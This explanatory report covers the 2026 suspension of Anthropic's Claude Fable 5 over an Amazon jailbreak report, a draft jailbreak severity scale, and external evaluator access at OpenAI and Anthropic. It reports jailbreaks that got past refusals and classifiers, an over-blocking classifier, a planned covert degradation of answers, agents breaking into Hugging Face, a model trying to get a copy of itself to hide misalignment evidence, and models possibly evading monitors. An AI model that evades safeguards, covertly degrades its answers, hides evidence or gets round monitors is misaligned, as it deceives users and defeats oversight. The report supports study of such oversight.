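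The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

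Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to her account, quoted in *16th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused their first request, and they got their results through routine programming requests and a good deal of manual work. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, because defenders need models that can do this. Willison agreed, arguing that coding models are meant to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

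Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one, including Claude Haiku 4.5, by far the least capable of Anthropic's recent models. This is the strongest point in the company's favour. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone who has the report can repeat the comparison, and Amazon worked with the company on reviewing the evidence. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* concluded that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, while admitting that Techzine knew little of the specifics.

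The government never published its case, so the best account of it comes from unnamed officials. One person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the report as isolated. The complaint is fair if Anthropic had the details in time, because its defence in depth depends on repairing jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

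Another official said that the administration did not regard rival models as threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos. This may be where the two sides really disagreed. The administration judged Fable 5 by what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, so it treated any way around them as a warning. Anthropic judged the report by what Fable 5 had actually done, all of which a cheaper model could do. Both concerns are reasonable, but the administration's would justify restricting any very capable model, however good its filters, since Anthropic itself had said that every filter has gaps.

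Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would halt all new releases by the leading developers. But the company had helped create the alarm. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed out that Anthropic had warned for months about the danger of Mythos-class models, and now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same. These positions only partly conflict, because the warnings concerned the model without its safeguards.

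Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier also criticized the order, arguing in an essay that export controls barely address the risk, according to the summary in AInauten's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*. An American criminal with a jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one, and if Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, the capability described in Amazon's report was already available abroad.

### The return, with a stricter filter

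The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

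The new classifier blocks more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. It is doubtful that this makes anyone safer, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own comparison.

Fable 5's safeguards were already strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM, complained that it would not even read a blog post related to cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told the same outlet that safeguards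 like these are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the underlying model still has the capability. He thought they were worth having but unlikely to stop the most determined attackers.

One safeguard met so much opposition that Anthropic changed it within two days. The company had planned to give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be building rival language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or study it in the public interest. A tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard has degraded the answer. Anthropic agreed to switch these users openly to an Opus model instead.

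### Refusals, classifiers and real help

Much of the June dispute was over what counts as a jailbreak. The word can mean getting past the model's own refusal, getting past the classifiers around it, or getting help towards harm that the attacker could not have found elsewhere. The findings look quite different by each standard:

| Finding | Past the model's refusal? | Past the classifiers? | Help beyond other available tools? |
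|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's screenshots | Yes | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon's report | Yes | Yes, on borderline requests | No; weaker models did the same |
| AISI's test before launch | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

AISI's result was arguably the most worrying of the three, since its testers got answers about finding and exploiting flaws and were still making progress. It was also in the system card on launch day. The press and the government gave it little attention, while a weaker finding by Amazon led to the model's withdrawal from the market. How a jailbreak reached officials, and who reported it, seems to have mattered more than what it unlocked.

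Anthropic changed how it used the word "jailbreak" during June. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. The two jailbreaks its bounty hunters found on simple tasks would hardly meet that standard, yet the company had counted them. On 30 June it adopted a broader meaning and described every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as "minor", which is more useful than arguing over whether they were real.

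The one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report may not be "minor". In a later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic put exploit development among the high-risk uses, and finding flaws that other models can find among the low-risk ones. Most of Amazon's results are low-risk by this standard, but the exploit code is a high-risk type of output. The classifiers therefore let through something they were meant to stop, although it didn't matter in this case because the capability involved was trivial.

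### A scale for jailbreaks

Software engineers have a standard scale for the severity of security flaws, but AI developers have no equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published the draft in early July as Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

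A reviewer adds up a jailbreak's scores on four axes: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A capability gain score of 4 means the jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts, while a score of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. A published jailbreak gets the maximum for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Reviewers can't lower the total, but they can raise it at their discretion, for example if the jailbreak exploits something that would take a long time to fix.

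On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Techzine suspects that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for the whole industry. That suspicion is understandable, since the first dispute the draft would have settled is Anthropic's own, and in its favour. But comparing a jailbreak with what other tools can do is a sensible way to separate dangerous findings from embarrassing ones, and critics can run the comparison independently.

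The draft has other weaknesses. Discoverability makes the score depend on the finder's behaviour as well as the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate higher if Pliny posted it than if AISI reported it privately. That helps in deciding how quickly to respond, but it makes the score a poor measure of how good the safeguards were. Capability gain also depends on what competitors have released. If every developer grades its jailbreaks against rival models that keep getting better at hacking, the scores could all stay low even as the danger from all the models grows. The scale covers only cybersecurity, and it does not bind governments.

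Alongside the draft, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic said it would staff the main reporting channels around the clock and start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the worst kind. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and notice of significant jailbreaks. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft on its web page and was inviting comments.

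### Whether an open trial would have prevented it

Anthropic had in effect run an open trial of the filters on Opus 4.8 before launch, and none of the 100,000 attempts led it to the problem that Amazon reported. The bounty's rules probably explain why. Anthropic paid hunters to complete offensive tasks, such as exploiting flaws and writing ransomware, whereas Amazon's researchers got the model to do borderline work that any defender might want done. A hunter who had found the same thing would have had little reason to report it, since the report might not have earned anything.

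A trial that accepted any finding, like the contest Schneier and his colleagues held for their cipher Twofish, would have had a better chance of finding these methods. It could have turned up Pliny's within hours, and perhaps Amazon's. Anthropic could then have decided before launch which of them counted as failures, and published that decision with its claim. Critics would then have found it harder to present a known borderline case as a breach, and Anthropic would have found it harder to respond to one by narrowing its definition of a jailbreak.

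It is much less clear that an open trial would have stopped the government. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected. US government testers had also taken part in the red teaming. Officials therefore knew the model was coming and could have known, at least from the launch post, that it would have jailbreaks. They lacked an agreed way to decide whether a particular jailbreak mattered. The order President Trump signed on 2 June invited developers to submit models for review before release, but The Decoder reported that the process was apparently not yet in place ten days later.

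Anthropic also did not need the public's help to ask Amazon's researchers for their worst findings, because Amazon was a Glasswing partner. AISI had not finished testing by launch day, and giving it more time would probably have revealed more about the safeguards than a larger crowd of testers would. A few weeks' delay might have been minor compared with what followed. The affair led to what one person described to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and Techzine reported that OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because of it.

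### Fable 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This wording appears to come from the draft scale, and it is weaker than the June claim of "no universal jailbreak", which was about breadth. The new claim would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks of high severity, one step below critical. It is also more relevant to users and governments, if outsiders accept the scale, because it concerns the harm a jailbreak could do.

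Fable 5.1 lets every customer search source code for vulnerabilities, the activity at the centre of Amazon's report less than three months earlier. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for other cybersecurity requests because the new model is better at hacking than Fable 5, but it reported that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5.

The alignment claim from June needed a bigger correction. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" when it launched Fable 5, and the public argument that month did not address that rating. The August Risk Report raised it to "low", and the system card for Fable 5.1 repeated the new rating, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people without being jailbroken.

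## Who picks the testers, what they may see and what they may publish

Several outsiders tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and each was independent of Anthropic in one way but not in another. AISI is a government institute, but Anthropic decided when AISI got the model. Amazon, whose researchers also tested it, is a separate company but a major investor in Anthropic. Pliny had no obligations to Anthropic, but he had only the access that any customer has.

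A tester's independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, what they can see and who controls what they publish. House surveys raise the same questions. A surveyor hired by the seller may have access to every room and a reason to play down defects, while one hired by the buyer has no such reason but may be kept out of some rooms. If the contract lets the seller remove paragraphs, the buyer can't fully rely on either report.

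### What each access level lets a tester check

Testers' access can range from the chat window alone to a model's weights, its training data and the developer's staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, which only lets testers send a model messages and read its answers. According to the paper, access to the weights would let testers run stronger attacks on a model, study how it reaches an answer and retrain it to see what it is capable of. The developer's documents and data would help them choose what to test. Apollo Research contributed to the work, and a summary on its *All Science Papers* page adds that looking inside a model can help explain why it behaves as it does.

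Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Information from inside the company is a further help, so a fuller scale looks roughly like this:

| What the tester gets | What the tester can check | What the tester still can't check |
|---|---|---|
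| The product on sale | Whether the safeguards stop jailbreaks | What the model can do without them |
| An unreleased model, perhaps with its filters off and its chain of thought visible | Dangerous abilities, and how much protection the filters add | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is | Abilities that only retraining would bring out |
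| The weights, with freedom to retrain the model | Hidden abilities, and possible signs of deception inside the network | Where a bad tendency came from |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour | How the company uses the model from day to day |
| Staff, code and monitoring systems | Whether the company does what it says it does | What nobody at the company knows or will admit |

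Word probabilities help testers measure rare failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. If a model gives some forbidden answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester who can only ask questions may need hundreds of thousands of attempts to see it. If the tester can also see the probability of each word, they can multiply these to get the chance of that answer, but only for one exact wording.

Limited evidence suggests that testers with deeper access find more. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams with the weights and training data found the planted objective, and the team without them did not. Charnock and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which testers with access to a model's internal state got more robust results than black-box testers.

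In a summary on its *All Governances Papers* page, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, partly because the model may recognise a test without this appearing in its chain of thought. With that access, evaluators can "steer" the model by altering its activations, for example to weaken its suspicion that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Evaluators used this kind of steering on Claude Mythos Preview.

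Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels for these evaluations. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL2 adds access to some of the model's internals and substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 gives full access to the model and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. This is somewhat circular, because someone has to judge how much a model's abilities have grown before choosing how closely outsiders may examine it. If that person works for the developer, a model whose abilities the developer has underestimated will get a shallower test.

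Testers have also had little time. miclchen collected the dates for several releases in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days with GPT-5.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but adaptive attacks take longer, as AISI found with Fable 5.

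### What tests of a finished model miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

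Apollo also argues more generally that a model can do serious harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. An outsider who receives a finished model can't test any of that. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident is a strong example.

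METR (2026) had raised a related problem in June, after assessing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults of this kind, because the model might have learned to evade the monitors. METR said evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether it had.

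### Levels of assurance

Access is only part of what makes a conclusion trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for the other factors. In frontier AI auditing, as the paper defines it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

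At each higher step of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely less on the company's word. They recommend AAL-1, which is about the best that anyone does now, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors also see more confidential information and examine the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

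A tester can see a good deal of secret material and still offer little assurance. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, the reviewers read a confidential version but had to take the evidence in it as given.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, AISI's results on Fable 5's safeguards would have expired within a month, because Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones the company chose. The company could correct factual errors, and its board and executives would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

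To keep auditors honest, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit.

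The paper argues for more auditing, and some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, auditors that are likely to get work under such a system. Readers should know about this interest, but it is no reason to reject the paper, and not all the co-authors endorsed every part of it.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works temporarily on the developer's premises or in its systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried this arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA reported that each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

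The testers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important.

A separate investigation that summer had a better rule for disclosing redactions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. It opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The statement gave readers the information they most needed without revealing any secrets.

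The investigators had very little time, however. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

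Six days later, Anthropic announced its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broad role that includes red teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

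Anthropic pays for this work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though the company thinks pooled or government funding should take over in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on what they find.

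The letter does not rule out a fee from Anthropic, provided the fee is the same whatever Accenture reports. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping companies deploy AI. If Claude is an important part of that work, Accenture could lose customers over a damaging report even if Anthropic paid the full fee. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, which gives it an advantage over a small nonprofit.

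The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It shares that information with evaluators instead, and they publish their evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

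METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

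METR was the only evaluator with this much access when Anthropic announced the arrangement in October. Evaluators at the next level down get less information but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, testers such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR funds its own work and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics still doubt its independence. The Straits Times reports that one of them, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Critics can at least check METR's reasoning because METR controls what it publishes, which is hardly possible when an evaluator needs permission to publish.

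### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced that it would embed four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for working on site, settling disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said evaluators would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation.

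Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the question as whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The agreement turns this question into claims that Apollo can try to refute, and they are more specific than most alignment claims about what an outsider should look for. Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not incentivise subversion, strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

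UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo can publish what those employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report. Apollo's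 right to explain the gap in public partly remedies this.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends.

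OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information in Transluce's report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take complaints. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

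METR is to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, and will look for problems during training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this seemed "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

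| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluators | Who pays | What they can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to one researcher from each | METR takes no money from AI companies | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | The public got a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
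| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI, which also selects the staff Apollo may talk to | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Agreed models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact evidence; Apollo can explain how that limits its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Records and versions of the model from one training run | Reports to follow, under OpenAI's publication protocol |
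| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | OpenAI, which approves each person | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | A few models, selected alignment tests and their transcripts | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI | Mowshowitz compares it to contract work | The internals of models in training | Goodfire will publish some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI |
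| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | METR | Tools and systems like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | METR, with narrow redactions that it can comment on |
| Accenture at Anthropic, from September | Anthropic | Anthropic | Planned to be comparable to what an employee sees | No agreed standard when Anthropic announced it |

The developer chose the testers in every case. Different publication rules and the evaluators' refusal of payment have reduced the influence this gave developers, but a company can still decline to renew an arrangement it dislikes.

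### What the critics object to

OpenAI's November terms disappointed many safety researchers because Altman had promised more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's Slack. She compared their position to being an "employee" with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

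When a company lists staff for evaluators to talk to, it is least likely to include the employees who are most likely to reveal a problem. Employees with something awkward to say may also not want the company involved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to staff who are not on the list.

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It compared OpenAI's agreements with evaluators to METR's October proposal for assessing unreleased models, which says that outside experts should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" would have on similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI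 itself acknowledged in a footnote that its first assignment for METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

Three safety researchers also criticised the agreements. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had seen outside evaluators negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz pointed out that the firings, justified or not, might discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

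Mowshowitz also noticed that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He called the evaluators "credible partners" and was glad that the work was happening when nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. His mixed assessment seems right. The agreements give outsiders more access than they have usually had, but less than Altman described.

Within three weeks, Apollo was criticising its own pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had warned in September, in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations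 might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo's right to speak publicly about the conditions of its work has already proved useful, since without it outsiders might not have learned of the dispute until the final report.

Evaluators may also hold back to stay on good terms with the companies they test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with several companies. METR stood by its conclusions but avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it asked for clearer standards on what future evaluators and the public should learn. According to one reader of the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The reader concluded that the evaluator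 needs the relationship more than the company does. METR may therefore be honest in what it writes and still leave out something that a financial auditor, whom the law requires companies to hire, would have included.

### Why companies hold back

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival, according to CNA. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this could happen even if everyone behaves well, because a researcher who has seen one company's solution can't forget it while studying another's.

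Charnock and colleagues list other risks. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

Other industries already deal with most of the problems of showing secrets to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, rooms for reading documents on site, logs of who opened what, and one person to liaise with the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show their secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers. These precautions are less reassuring when the secret is an idea that an evaluator can remember, which is a reason for waiting periods before an evaluator takes a job with a competitor.

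The fear of leaks is a good reason for OpenAI to vet evaluators, have them use company laptops and keep architectural details out of reports. It is a weaker reason for a general right to redact non-public information, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic faces the same rivals and has agreed to limit its redactions to a short list of categories. That arrangement is only weeks old, and METR has not yet published a seriously embarrassing report under it, so nobody knows whether Anthropic will keep to the list when it is tempted not to.

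OpenAI's other defence is that no standards exist. In a statement to NPR, the American public broadcaster, the company said it expected to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices. Its agreement with Transluce includes plans for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### What companies have promised and what governments require

The best-known early promise by companies came in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed at the White House to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out in part by independent experts. The commitment was voluntary and did not say how much outside testing was enough, so a company that invited one consultant for an afternoon could claim to have kept it. It also set no conditions on what a company could say about the results.

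California's SB 53 requires disclosure instead. Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they use third parties, and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This is the part of the law that most directly concerns claims of success, but it applies after a company has made the claim and doesn't require an outside check beforehand.

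New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents. Neither state's law requires developers to wait for outside tests before announcing success.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing, though their own staff can do it. Companies can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well.

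The clause has two main exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early, found no qualified evaluator, and allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception again depends on the developer's own view of its model, and the second could become common if there are too few evaluators.

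The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not specify what this means in practice, only that it may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. They interpret these three standards as corresponding to their AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a developer could correctly call black-box access with minimal information "appropriate" for some models.

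Because signatories assess these risks before putting a model on the market, the Code generally requires outside testing before release, with some exceptions. It comes closer than the American laws to the strongest demand of open-testing advocates, but the developer chooses the testers and the public takes no part. The Code does not regulate launch posts, so a developer could announce excellent safety results before the outside evaluators had finished, as long as it did not release the model.

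In the United States, government review under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary, so the order doesn't require developers to wait for a review before publishing a claim. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't see what a model has to pass or how long testers get with it.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes a requirement to complete the assessment before a release or an announcement. Both companies have cited the accord in support of their new arrangements, which have different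 publication rules. At Anthropic, METR can publish without approval, while at OpenAI, Transluce can't publish anything about the models that OpenAI keeps for itself.
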